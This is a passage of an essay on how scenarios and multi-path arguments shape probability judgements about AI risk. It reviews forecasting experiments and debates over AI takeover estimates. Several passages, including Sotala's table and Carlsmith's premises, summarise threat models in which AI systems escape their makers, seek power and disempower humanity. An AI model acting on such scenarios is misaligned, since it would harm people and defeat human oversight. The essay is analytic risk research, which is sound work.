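The table compares the experts' first answers with their answers at the end of the day. An answer counts as changed if the recommendation or level of confidence was different.

| | Study I: a state transport department | Study II: an ocean port |
|---|---|---|
| Investments | 16 | 15 |
| Pairs of answers | 343 | 285 |
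| Pairs that changed | 55.1% | 69.5% |
| Confidence before | 46% of answers "highly certain" | Average of 0.811 |
| Confidence after | 46% of answers "highly certain" | Average of 0.814 |

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, which appears to summarise this research, says that participants' confidence "never wavered". This was true only on average, because individual experts became more or less sure of particular investments and these changes cancelled out.

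The agencies needed every expert's advice, so these studies had no control group either. People who answer the same fifteen questions twice, several days apart, will change some of their answers anyway, especially on a seven-point scale like the one in Study II. Such random changes would also leave the average where it was, so the table alone gives little reason to think the scenarios had any effect.

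The direction of the changes is better evidence, because it matched the scenarios in a way that random changes would not. After the morning session in Study II, 63% of changed answers about investments that the expert's own group had voted useful in its scenario had become more favourable, compared with 47% of all changed answers. For investments the group had voted wasteful, 69% of changed answers had become less favourable, compared with 53% overall.

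Still, the same experts voted on what counted as "useful" and then filled in the questionnaire. An expert who has just defended a rail line in front of colleagues may keep supporting it to be consistent. If the scenarios do cause the pattern, officials given a story about runaway AI progress would probably want different policies by the end of a workshop than officials given a story about stagnation.

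Experts who were certain at the start changed their answers least. In Study II, they altered 37% of their answers after the morning session, compared with 71% for the experts as a whole. Part of that gap comes from the scale, because someone already at the top cannot become surer of the same answer.

### Flexible and robust choices

The third workshop, at a federal agency, measured choices instead of confidence. Before and after the workshop, 27 experts picked one of four ways to fund each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as border crossings and highway corridors. The least flexible option committed the money to specific projects, and the most flexible only set money aside for that kind of infrastructure. The least flexible option fell from 65% of the experts' choices to 50%, and the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%.

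Phadnis and colleagues' statistical test treated the 351 pairs of answers as independent, although each expert supplied 13 of them, so the result is less certain than the test implies. Flexibility also isn't always an advantage. The researchers suggest many experts may have stuck with specific projects because American roads and bridges needed repair whatever happened.

In *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery with several competing goals and a very uncertain future. Everyone used a computer tool to explore a large set of strategies, but the tool presented the future to some people as scenarios and to others as a forecast. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but those who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to choose robust strategies, which do reasonably well across all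 the futures. The main reason seems to be that they paid more attention to the worst cases.

Whether a robust strategy is better depends on the odds. Suppose one plan earns $100 million if fish stocks stay healthy and nothing if they collapse, while a cautious plan earns $80 million either way. The cautious plan is better on average only if the chance of collapse is above 20%. Someone who cares mainly about avoiding ruin might choose it at 5%. But someone who chooses it because a vivid collapse scenario stuck in her mind hasn't worked out whether collapse is likely enough to justify it. The same is true of an official who picks a cautious AI policy after reading about an AI takeover.

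*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) used a business game in which the right answer was known. Players had to abandon a strategy that had been working in order to succeed in later rounds. Those who had imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and so more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less when players had done very well with the old strategy, much as the scenarios had least effect on the most certain transport experts. But in a game where the old strategy kept working, the same willingness to switch would have cost players money.

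### When people think scenarios helped

The last of the three student experiments, *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013), examined framing bias, the tendency to judge the same option differently depending on how someone describes it. For example, a manager might approve a project when told it has a 70% chance of success but reject it when told it has a 30% chance of failure. Among 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced this bias, and it improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did. But according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated the quality of their own decisions.

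A later experiment, reported in *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019), gives a reason to distrust such ratings. In it, 68 business students saw charts of the past 20 weeks' demand for six phones and tablets, forecast the next week's demand, and then decided how many of each product to make. A control group saw only the charts. The other two groups also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, worded mildly for one group and strongly for the other.

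The researchers had generated the figures at random around a fixed average of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125.

| Group | Average forecast error (units) | Expected sales from the production plan (units) |
|---|---|---|
| Charts only | 16.9 | 665 |
| Charts and mild scenarios | 24.3 | 628 |
| Charts and strong scenarios | 23.4 | 643 |

Students with scenarios made worse forecasts and production plans than students without them, and were no less overconfident. Across all three groups, only 6 of 408 answers allowed for as much variation in demand as there really was. Yet the students who had read scenarios rated them above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting.

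Goodwin and colleagues think the scenarios strengthened people's tendency to mistake a random rise in the latest week's demand for the start of a trend. Students who had just seen demand rise seem to have concentrated on the optimistic scenario and ignored the other. In the steadier series, each extra unit of demand in the latest week raised the forecast by about 1.1 units without scenarios and 1.5 with them. After a week of impressive AI news, a reader of AI scenarios might likewise pay attention only to the one with fast progress.

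The experiment put scenarios at a disadvantage, because its numbers came from a formula and stories about suppliers and reviews could not contain any useful information about them, as a real scenario might. Still, the experiment shows that a balanced pair of stories does not always lead to a balanced judgment, and that people may not notice when the stories have misled them.

A second scenario can also change how people interpret the first. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports two experiments in which people forecast product demand or a stock market index, assuming that a best or worst case had come true. Reading about one case changed their forecasts for the other, which it should not have done, since the two cases describe different futures. Someone who reads both endings of *AI 2027* may therefore picture the bad future differently from someone who reads only the bad ending.

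### Probabilities that add up to 158%

The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics for his book *Expert Political Judgment*, and he ran scenario exercises with some of the experts. In one, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, they considered whether Canada would break up. According to Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, their probabilities for the basic outcomes added up to 100%, as they should. When Tetlock divided the question into more specific paths, with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of hostility, their probabilities added up to 158% on average.

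Tetlock distinguishes experts he calls hedgehogs, who apply one big idea to everything, from foxes, who combine many smaller ones. Foxes had generally been better forecasters, but they did worst here, with an average total of 209%. Bryan Caplan adds in an Econlib post (2006) that foxes who specialised in the subject were the most affected. Hedgehogs avoided much of the error because they dismissed the odder possibilities.

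A forecaster can make the figures consistent by scaling them down until they add up to 100%, but this does not remove the distortion. For example, an invented expert starts with a 25% chance that Canada breaks up and a 75% chance that it survives. After picturing four ways it could break up, he gives each of them 20% and gives survival 78%, for a total of 158%. Once he scales everything down, the chance of a break-up is 80 out of 158, or 51%, about double his original estimate. When Tetlock's experts made this kind of adjustment, the foxes' accuracy still fell to about the level of the hedgehogs'.

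Schoemaker's remedy overshot here. The experts took unlikely futures more seriously, as he intended, but they did not lower the probabilities they gave to other futures to compensate. In Hirt and Markman's baseball study, by contrast, a plausible second team reduced the chance people gave to the first.

Caplan also reports that the experts raised their probabilities for events that then did not happen, both in the Canada exercise and in a similar one on the Japanese economy. This is weaker evidence than the totals. A total of 158% is wrong whatever happens, but someone who raised an event's probability from 20% to 40% may have been right to do so even though the event didn't happen, because events with a 40% chance usually don't.

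In a discussion published by Edge, Tetlock said that scenarios can make people "attribute too much probability to too many possibilities". He still recommends them for thinking about the past, because imagining how events might have gone differently reminds people how little they knew beforehand.

### Scenario training in a forecasting tournament

Tetlock later took part in a much larger test that scored people's probabilities against what happened. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes a contest that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2013. In the first year, about 1,600 volunteers forecast world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. The researchers randomly assigned them to scenario training, probability training, or no training, with each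 type of training lasting about 45 minutes. They also assigned some to work alone, some to work alone but see others' forecasts, and some to work in teams.

Scenario training taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. Probability training taught them to look up how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

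The researchers scored each forecast by adding up the squared differences between the probabilities and the result, so that 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecaster who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. These are the average scores for forecasts made in the first week of a question:

| | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
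|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Working in teams | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |

Over the whole year, people with scenario training were significantly more accurate than people with no training, and people with probability training were more accurate still. The benefit of scenario training was small and not entirely consistent. In the last week of a question, for example, teams with scenario training scored 0.24 and untrained teams 0.22. In the second year, the researchers kept only the probability training.

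The result looks like the opposite of the Canadian exercise, but the scenario training warned people against the error made there, letting the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to more than 100%. It also warned them not to predict too much change. Mellers and colleagues did not test the warnings separately from the imagining, so the warnings may have contributed as much to the improvement as the imagining did. A publisher of AI scenarios could easily apply the first warning by asking readers to divide 100 points among the stories and "something else".

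The questions stayed open for about 100 days on average, and forecasters could see their scores as they went along. Someone forecasting what AI will be like in 2040 gets no such feedback and has few similar past events to look up.

### Wider uncertainty, better decisions and more accurate probabilities

Reading scenarios can make people less certain, improve their decisions, or make their probabilities more accurate. Each effect can happen without the others, though people who recommend scenarios often fail to distinguish them. In the earlier example, a government should pay for AI inspectors only if the chance of one developer dominating is above 25%. The table compares three officials who read the same set of scenarios, in a hypothetical case where the best estimate of that chance from the available evidence is 40%.

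| | Chance before reading | Chance after reading | Uncertainty | Decision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First official | 10% | 20% | Greater | Still rejects the inspectors, wrongly | Better |
| Second official | 20% | 65% | Slightly greater | Now pays for them, rightly | Worse |
| Third official | 30% | 45% | Greater | Still pays for them, rightly | Better |

The second official shows a problem with judging scenarios by the decisions people make afterwards. She now makes the right choice, but her estimate is further from 40% than before, and she could waste money on the next decision that depends on it.

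Each effect also needs a different kind of evidence. Schoemaker could detect wider ranges by comparing his students' answers before and after, but wider ranges are an improvement only if the old ones were too narrow. To show that decisions improved, a researcher has to know which choice was right. Healey and Hodgkinson knew because the game had a winning strategy, but the transport agencies will not know for decades whether they chose well. Measuring accuracy takes many forecasts and a record of what happened, which is why the best evidence on it comes from a tournament with 85 questions in its first year. Researchers could test within an afternoon whether reading a single set of AI scenarios once made people less certain, but they could not tell from that test whether the added uncertainty was justified.

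## Arguing that many paths lead to the same outcome

A writer can tell a single story, without branching endings or a set of scenarios, and then argue that the outcome does not depend on it. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, combines a takeover story with a general argument in this way. Eli Lifland similarly said that disaster is overdetermined once everyone defers to AI systems with the wrong goals.

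The general part is usually a disjunctive argument that the outcome is likely because any one of several paths would lead to it. Knowing the probability of an exact story, such as the one about the electricity grid, doesn't tell us how likely people are to lose control in some other way. A disjunctive argument is meant to show that those other ways are likely.

### What several routes add up to

Suppose people could lose control of AI in five ways, each with a 5% chance of happening. If the five are independent, the chance that none of them happens is 0.95⁵, or 77%. That leaves a 23% chance that at least one does.

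The total is lower if the routes share a premise. Suppose all five can begin only after some company builds an AI system that can outwit its makers, and the chance of this happening is 30%. If that happens, each route has a one-in-six chance, so each still has a 5% chance overall. But the total is now 0.3 × (1 − (5/6)⁵), or about 18%.

| Number of routes, each with a 5% chance | Total if the routes are independent | Total if all of them need the shared premise |
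|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 18% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% |
| 20 | 64% | 29% |

Adding more routes cannot raise the last column above 30%, because every route depends on the shared premise. A sixth route would raise the total only from 18% to 20%, while evidence that doubled the chance of the premise to 60% would raise it to 36%. A writer who already has five routes will therefore usually gain more by defending the shared premise than by thinking of another route.

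A disjunctive argument can also support a premise that the scenarios share. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) uses one to support the premise that AI able to do science and engineering could quickly outperform humans. Such a system might think faster or be far better at mathematics, for example, and the essay contends that several of these advantages would each be enough. If that is right, the premise is more probable, which raises the upper limit on the scenarios' combined probability. Readers still have to judge any other shared premise separately, such as whether the system would have harmful goals.

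### Sotala's alternatives to each step

Sotala's chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* (2018) argues that many paths could lead to catastrophe. In a summary, *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, he writes that most discussions assumed a story in which researchers build a general AI that becomes superintelligent, escapes and takes over the world. He worried that people who concentrated on this story would overlook others. He also agreed with critics that it had many burdensome details, the same complaint that Yudkowsky makes about futurists.

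Sotala's answer was to look for alternatives to each part of the story.

| In the usual story | Alternatives |
|---|---|
| The AI becomes better than humans at everything | It is good enough at one dangerous thing, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or manipulating people, or people gradually hand over power |
| It escapes from its makers | They release it for profit, on principle, out of desperation or because they trust it, or they keep it confined but always follow its advice |
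| It waits until it can take over the world | It acts early, because a rival AI might act first |
| There is one AI | There are several |

He then combined these into four example scenarios. In "The wars of the desperate AIs", several fairly weak systems turn against humanity despite poor odds, because each expects worse odds once a stronger rival appears. They do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

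Alternatives like these can raise the probability a great deal. Each of the seven steps in the electricity grid story has a 70% chance. Suppose that whenever a step doesn't happen as written, there is a 50% chance that something else happens that has the same effect on the story. For instance, the company's board might release the system to please investors rather than because it fears a rival. Each step then has an 85% chance of happening in one form or another, and the chance of all seven happening rises from 8% to 32%.

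The gain in probability depends on the alternatives leading to the same outcome, and some of Sotala's don't. He counts an event as a catastrophe if it causes at least ten million deaths, which is far short of a world takeover. A broader outcome is necessarily more probable, so part of the increase comes from defining the outcome more broadly. Sotala argues that a smaller catastrophe could weaken institutions and so make a later, worse one more likely, but that is a further step with its own probability.

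A reader also cannot add up the chances of different paths. An earlier post, *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016), lists four ways in which AI systems could gain a decisive advantage over humans and points out that they can overlap. A system that had gradually acquired power could later find a way to make itself far more capable, and adding the two chances would count that future twice.

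### Soares's list of things that must go right

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a reference page on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a 2022 argument by Soares as its example of a disjunctive model. Soares, who works at MIRI, put the chance of ruin from AI in our lifetimes above 90%. People kept asking how he could be so sure of something that seemed to need so many things to go wrong. He replied that they had it backwards, because survival is what needs many things to go right:

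1. The state of the world has to allow a good outcome. There must be some way of using advanced AI to prevent disaster, and a leading organisation must know of it and accept it. That organisation needs enough time to make its AI safe, and governments must not get in the way.
2. Researchers have to solve the technical problem. They must work closely with the people building AI, see every lethal difficulty early enough, and do much of the work before any such AI exists to study.
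3. The organisation that gets there first has to behave well. Its staff must care about safety in the right way, tell real solutions from fake ones, notice warning signs, and avoid splitting up or leaking what they know.

If survival has several requirements, failing to meet any one of them leads to disaster, so a list of those requirements is also a list of paths to disaster. With ten independent requirements that each have an 80% chance of being met, humanity would have only an 11% chance of meeting them all.

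Soares accepts that his requirements are not independent, because a civilisation competent enough to meet one will probably meet others. Suppose there is a 30% chance that humanity turns out to be highly competent about AI and meets all ten requirements, and that otherwise it has a 71% chance of meeting each one. Each requirement still has about an 80% chance of being met overall, but the chance of meeting all ten is now 32%, and adding more requirements can't push it below 30%. Soares says that, however many problems he lists, his own estimate of the chance of survival can't fall below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, though he thinks that chance is small.

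He also says that some requirements can make up for others, so a very good technical solution might rescue a badly run organisation. One commenter noticed that Soares does not list the premise that an AI system which turned against humanity would win. If it might lose, humanity could fail a requirement and still survive. In the version with ten independent requirements, there is an 89% chance that at least one fails, but if AI would win in only half of those futures, the chance of ruin is 45%. Another commenter defended the premise by pointing to the board game Go, where only about a year separated the first AI victory over a professional from the last human victory over the best AI.

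### Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

In the best-known model on the other side, catastrophe requires many things to happen. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, set out six premises about the period up to 2070 and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Chance, given the earlier premises | Chance of everything so far |
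|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand how to gain power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look worth using | 40% | 21% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
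| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5% |

In May 2022, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

His premises are broader than the details of a story. None of them mentions a company, a country or a weapon, and the fifth covers every way in which AI systems could go from causing serious damage to taking power from everyone. Even so, he wrote that the argument felt to him like "a very specific way things could go". He described the product as a lower bound, because AI systems could seize power without all six premises being true. For example, somebody might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives. He thought such cases might add another percentage point or two. When he tried low and high figures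 for each premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

Another writer, posting online, reached almost the same number for the first project to build artificial general intelligence. The estimate of 5.25% comes from multiplying the probabilities of four conditions: the system pursues goals in a way that gives it reason to take over (35%), its makers fail to align it (25%), it gains access to resources in the real world (75%), and it is powerful enough to succeed (80%). Much more pessimistic figures of 65%, 85%, 85% and 95% still give less than 50%.

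But the same writer put the total risk at about 25%, because although a disaster requires several things to go wrong within one project, there will be many projects and any of them could end in disaster. Five independent projects with a 5.25% chance each would bring the total to 24%. The writer expects the projects' outcomes to be closely linked and later projects to be safer as developers learn, so the total grows more slowly than that.

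### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people who multiply steps in this way usually get an answer that is far too low, and in 2016 he named this mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example was an August 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, or about 2% for all six. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

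Yudkowsky blames three errors:

- People don't revise their view of the later stages enough. Someone who imagines Trump passing four stages should conclude that he is a much stronger candidate than he seemed, and raise his chances at the fifth.
- They forget that there may be a way to reach the outcome without passing every stage.
- They avoid extreme probabilities, so a sceptic can make anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

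Yudkowsky's harshest criticism was of Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that frozen people could one day be revived. Kaufman denied making the first two errors. He said his probabilities already assumed that the earlier stages had gone well, and that he had left out other paths because he thought one was far likelier than the rest. A commenter who had worked on the Good Judgment Project, which ran the forecasting experiment with scenario training, recalled that its top forecasters multiplied stages all the time. So the method can work when skilled forecasters use it. The Trump case shows what happens when someone treats linked stages as independent, but it is a single case that Yudkowsky chose because the forecast was going wrong.

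*Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Soares, 2021) applies the criticism to the six premises. Someone trying to sound reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability near 50%, so their final estimate drifts towards 1 in 2ⁿ for *n* steps. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% falls between them. Soares also made his own estimates both ways from the same beliefs, and got a 77% chance of catastrophe with three steps and 69% with Carlsmith's six.

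Carlsmith replied that some predictions do need many separate things to happen, such as a prediction that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards, on New Year's Day, be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. He thought the skill lies in dividing an argument where it naturally divides. If one fact, such as very sudden AI progress, would make several steps more likely, it should be its own premise. He also doubted that his six premises missed many routes. As far as he could see, futures in which one of them is false accounted for nowhere near half of the total risk.

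### Many ways to survive

Carlsmith's appendix restates his argument in terms of survival. Humanity avoids this kind of catastrophe if at least one of six conditions holds, for example if nobody can build such AI by 2070, if there is little incentive to build it, or if making it safe turns out not to be much harder. By his figures, the chance of this is 95%. Modeling catastrophe as a chain of steps that must all happen therefore makes survival look easy, because any one of the six conditions is enough.

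*AI Survival Stories*, by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, bases its whole analysis on this version of the argument. It describes four main ways humanity could survive and argues that each faces serious difficulties.

| Survival story | What saves humanity | A difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientists never find a way to make AI powerful enough to be a threat | AI can help to improve AI |
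| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Developers are in a race, and all of them would have to stop |
| Alignment | Powerful AI systems have no goal that leads them to destroy humanity | They compete with humans for resources and control |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | Small chances of failure build up over thousands of years |

Humanity dies out or loses its autonomy only if all four survival stories fail. Someone who gives each story a 50% chance, assuming the ones before it have failed, gets a 6.25% chance of destruction. Giving each story 90% lowers the risk to 0.01%, and giving each 10% raises it to 66%. A ninefold difference in the probability of each story therefore changes the risk by a factor of more than 6,000. Cappelen and his co-authors consider 90% for every story unreasonable, and conclude that the risk is probably at least 5%.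 Their estimate covers a few thousand years, so it is a different claim from Carlsmith's 5% by 2070.

Focusing on survival stories is partly a way to shift the burden of proof. Critics can dismiss a disaster story as speculative, but when the subject is survival, they have to say what will save us, and their answers may be just as speculative. This is a fair demand, but an optimist can give the same reply as a pessimist, that she doesn't need to know which story will come true as long as one of them does.

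The result also depends on the number of stories, as Soares said of Carlsmith's steps. The three philosophers mention three ways a ban could happen: humanity might reflect on the danger, AI systems might persuade people, or accidents might frighten them. If a reader counts these separately, there are six survival stories instead of four. At 50% each, the chance of destruction falls from 6.25% to 1.6%, even though she has learned nothing new about AI.

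### Choosing a description

Any outcome can look conjunctive (many things must happen for it to occur) or disjunctive (it can happen in many ways). A writer who calls AI risk disjunctive therefore has to show why that description is better than the conjunctive one.

One test is whether each item on the list would be enough by itself to produce the outcome. Somebody might build the system out of curiosity, so a missing incentive doesn't guarantee survival. Nor does an organisation ignoring a warning sign guarantee disaster, because the system may be too weak to win. Many real models will mix conjunctive and disjunctive conditions. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes one such form, in which disaster happens if two conditions are both true, or if a third is true by itself.

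Another test comes from Soares's comments. He thought Carlsmith's survival version didn't test the original, because it used the same six premises in reverse. He suggested listing separately what survival needs, with invented figures as an example: at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a research culture that takes the problem seriously (60%). Together these have a 22.5% chance. A reader convinced by both this and Carlsmith's argument has given catastrophe 5% and survival 22.5%, leaving 72.5% of futures unexplained. She must have set at least one figure too low or left out some routes, and she will learn more from looking for the mistake than from either calculation alone.

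*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that small overestimates accumulate when someone combines many routes, just as small underestimates do when someone multiplies many stages. If twenty independent routes have a 1% chance each, the chance that at least one happens is 18%. If a writer overestimates each chance as 3%, the result is 46%. The same post notes that people rarely do this calculation. They just say that the case is disjunctive, so readers never see the overestimate.

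### How readers judge "any of these"

Without help, people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several things will happen. In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Bar-Hillel offered people choices between gambles, which Tversky and Kahneman describe in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). One gamble was to draw a red marble from a bag that was half red. Another was to draw red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, returning the marble each time (a 48% chance). A third was to draw red at least once in seven draws from a bag that was 10% red (a 52% chance).

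Most people preferred the 48% gamble to the 50% one, and the 50% gamble to the 52% one. They seem to have stayed too close to the chance of a single draw, which was high in one bag and low in the other. A reader who hears about five routes to disaster, each with a 5% chance, may likewise estimate a total not far above 5%. If the routes are independent, the total is 23%, and a writer who states it corrects that error. Tversky and Kahneman gave the example of a nuclear reactor, which can be quite likely to fail even if each of its many essential parts is very reliable.

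A list can also make people forget what it leaves out. Fischhoff and colleagues studied this in *Fault trees* (1978), using diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. One diagram showed why a car might not start, and people estimated how often each branch would be to blame. When the researchers removed several major branches, the share people assigned to "all other problems" should have risen from about 8% to 47% to cover the missing causes, but it rose to only 14%. Splitting one branch into two made people consider that cause more important, while adding detail to the branches had little effect.

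*Where is the fault in fault-trees* (1994) repeated the finding about missing branches and tested several explanations. The main reason seems to be that the missing causes don't come to mind. Someone who reads a list of four AI dangers may therefore give too little weight to a fifth, even if the list ends with "or something else". A writer who divides AI takeover into three entries but puts all human misuse into one will probably make takeover seem more important.

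### When listing the ways raises or lowers the estimate

Unpacking means listing the specific ways an event could happen instead of naming only the general event. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A rather than B is:

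P(A rather than B) = support for A ÷ (support for A + support for B)

Breaking an outcome down into specific possibilities reminds people of some they had overlooked and makes others more vivid, so they usually judge the outcome more likely. In one experiment, students estimated the percentage of American deaths due to various causes. Those who judged natural causes as a whole put them at 58%. When others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. Philip Tetlock's experts made the same kind of error when their probabilities for possible futures of Canada added up to 158%.

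The formula also shows why it matters whether a writer describes paths to disaster or survival stories. Suppose a reader's support for an AI catastrophe is 20 and her support for survival is 80, so she puts the risk at 20%. If a writer unpacks the catastrophe into several routes and its support doubles to 40, her estimate rises to 33%. If another writer then unpacks survival and its support doubles to 160, her estimate returns to 20%. Either list alone would have changed her estimate, and she can't tell from the size of the change whether she has learned something or has just spent longer thinking about one side.

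Unpacking an outcome into examples doesn't always raise people's estimate of its probability. *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (Sloman and colleagues, 2004) compared lists of typical and unusual examples. When people judged the chance that someone dies of "heart disease, cancer, stroke or any other disease", their answers were about the same as for "disease" alone. When the list named pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis instead, their answers were lower. Both lists end with "any other disease", so all three descriptions cover the same deaths. People who read "disease" probably think of the common ones anyway, so naming those adds little, while naming less common ones draws attention to causes that seem less likely.

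Carlson and Yates, in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found a related error. People very often judged "A or B" less likely than one of the two alone, which cannot be true. Their answers looked more like an average of the two likelihoods, and they had not misread the phrase as "A or B, but not both". If a reader gives one route to disaster a 30% chance and a second route 2%, the chance of either is at least 30%, but averaging them gives 16%. Yudkowsky thinks readers also average the claims in a story. Averaging makes a long story seem too likely and a long list of paths seem too unlikely.

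These experiments dealt with familiar subjects such as diseases and cars, not AI risks. The results are likely to differ for AI, because most people have no settled idea of a typical AI catastrophe. A reader who has never thought about the subject might raise her estimate of the risk after reading about almost any plausible route to catastrophe.

### Which paths to list

A weak or strange scenario can lower a reader's estimate of the outcome's probability, even though it can't lower the actual probability. The writer of a list should therefore begin with the few routes that readers will find most plausible and describe the rest in general terms. Suppose three routes have a 10% chance each and ten others have a 0.5% chance each, all independent. The first three give a total probability of 27%, and adding the other ten raises it only to 31%. Listing all ten to account for those four percentage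 points risks having readers remember the oddest one.

*Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, by contrast, identifies several dozen scenarios, which suits its purpose of showing researchers that no single solution will make AI safe. A list for the public could instead follow *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, which pairs each of thirteen AI dangers with real cases in which a similar pattern has caused serious harm. A precedent may make an unusual danger seem less odd, though nobody seems to have tested this with readers.

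In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, lists four broad ways AI could turn out very badly: catastrophic misuse, loss of control, a few people seizing power, and a shift of power towards authoritarian countries. His fifth category, "hot mess", covers futures in which many smaller failures combine and no single cause is to blame. He guesses that if AI does go badly, this is how it will happen. The fault-tree studies suggest that readers would underrate such a category if it appeared only as "other", so it helps that he names it and says it is the most likely.

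Barak keeps the paths separate because they need different remedies. Restricting access to the best AI models would make misuse harder, but it could also help a small group seize power. In a story by Cappelen and his co-authors, a safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible has happened, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger system gets past the device and destroys humanity. Even if disaster is likely by one path or another, a government has to know which paths are most likely before it can decide what to do.

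## Telling readers that a story is one of many

A writer can tell readers that other paths to a disaster exist without listing them. "One of many possible futures" is a typical wording, and adding it takes far less work than writing a second ending or a set of scenarios. Writers also introduce their stories as fiction, as a best guess, as a recommendation, or as one uncertain route to a certain outcome. Writers who use these descriptions are making different claims about probability, and some are making no claim about it at all.

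### Five statements about the same story

The reader who gave the electricity grid story an 8% chance put the chance that people lose control of AI, by that path or another, at 54%. The table shows how each statement applies to her view of the story.

| Statement | What it claims | Is it true on her figures? |
|---|---|---|
| This is fiction | The writer invented the events | Yes |
| This is one possible future | The exact story has some chance of happening | Yes, 8% |
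| The details are uncertain, but the outcome is not | The outcome is almost certain, whatever happens on the way | No, its chance is 54% |
| This is our best guess | No other story with as much detail is more likely | Perhaps |
| This is a recommendation | People should act as the characters do | No, the board should not have released the system |

Calling a story "one possible future" is a very weak claim. The phrase is equally true of a story in which AI cures every disease by 2031, and adding "of many" doesn't show readers whether the story's probability is 8% or one in a million.

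A best guess can also be very unlikely, because it only has to be more likely than each alternative. A writer who chooses the most likely next step each time may not even end up with the most likely story. In the electricity grid story, the reader thinks there is a 30% chance that the company never hands over its research. Suppose she is fairly sure that nothing dramatic would happen in that case, and gives an uneventful story a 25% chance. That story is then three times as likely as the disaster, although every step of the disaster was more likely than not.

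The most likely story also doesn't always have the most likely outcome. If one story has a 4% chance and ends in disaster, while 32 others have a 3% chance each and end well, the disaster story is the most likely single story, but the chance of a good outcome is 96%.

Recommending a scenario does not indicate how likely it is. The AI Futures Project, for example, recommends Plan A but gives it, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance.

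### What *AI 2027* tells its readers

In the foreword to *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues predict that superhuman AI will change the world more over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution did. They call the scenario their "best guess" about what that might look like. They say they wanted to be concrete and quantitative "even though this means depicting one of many possible futures". They add that the scenario is not a recommendation and that their goal is "predictive accuracy".

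These statements are consistent. A weather forecaster can say that rain at three o'clock is one of several possibilities, that it is her best guess, and that she is trying to be accurate. But she would normally also give a probability, such as 40%, and the foreword includes no probability for the story.

It also leaves out how likely a disaster is. The outright prediction is about the size of AI's impact, which could be good or bad. The phrase "best guess" doesn't make the likelihood clear either, because the scenario has two endings and they can't both be the most likely. Readers had to look elsewhere, such as Eli Lifland's interview on AXRP, to learn that the authors thought the race ending was more likely.

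The authors also use the word "fictional", but only for OpenBrain, a company they invented to avoid singling out a real one.

AI 2027 calls its own task "impossible" and compares it to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go. It argues that the attempt is still worthwhile, just as war games about Taiwan are for the American military. The foreword also quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who notes that nobody has a crystal ball but recommends the scenario because such work can raise important questions and illustrate risks. Bengio recommends it as an illustration, although its stated aim is accuracy.

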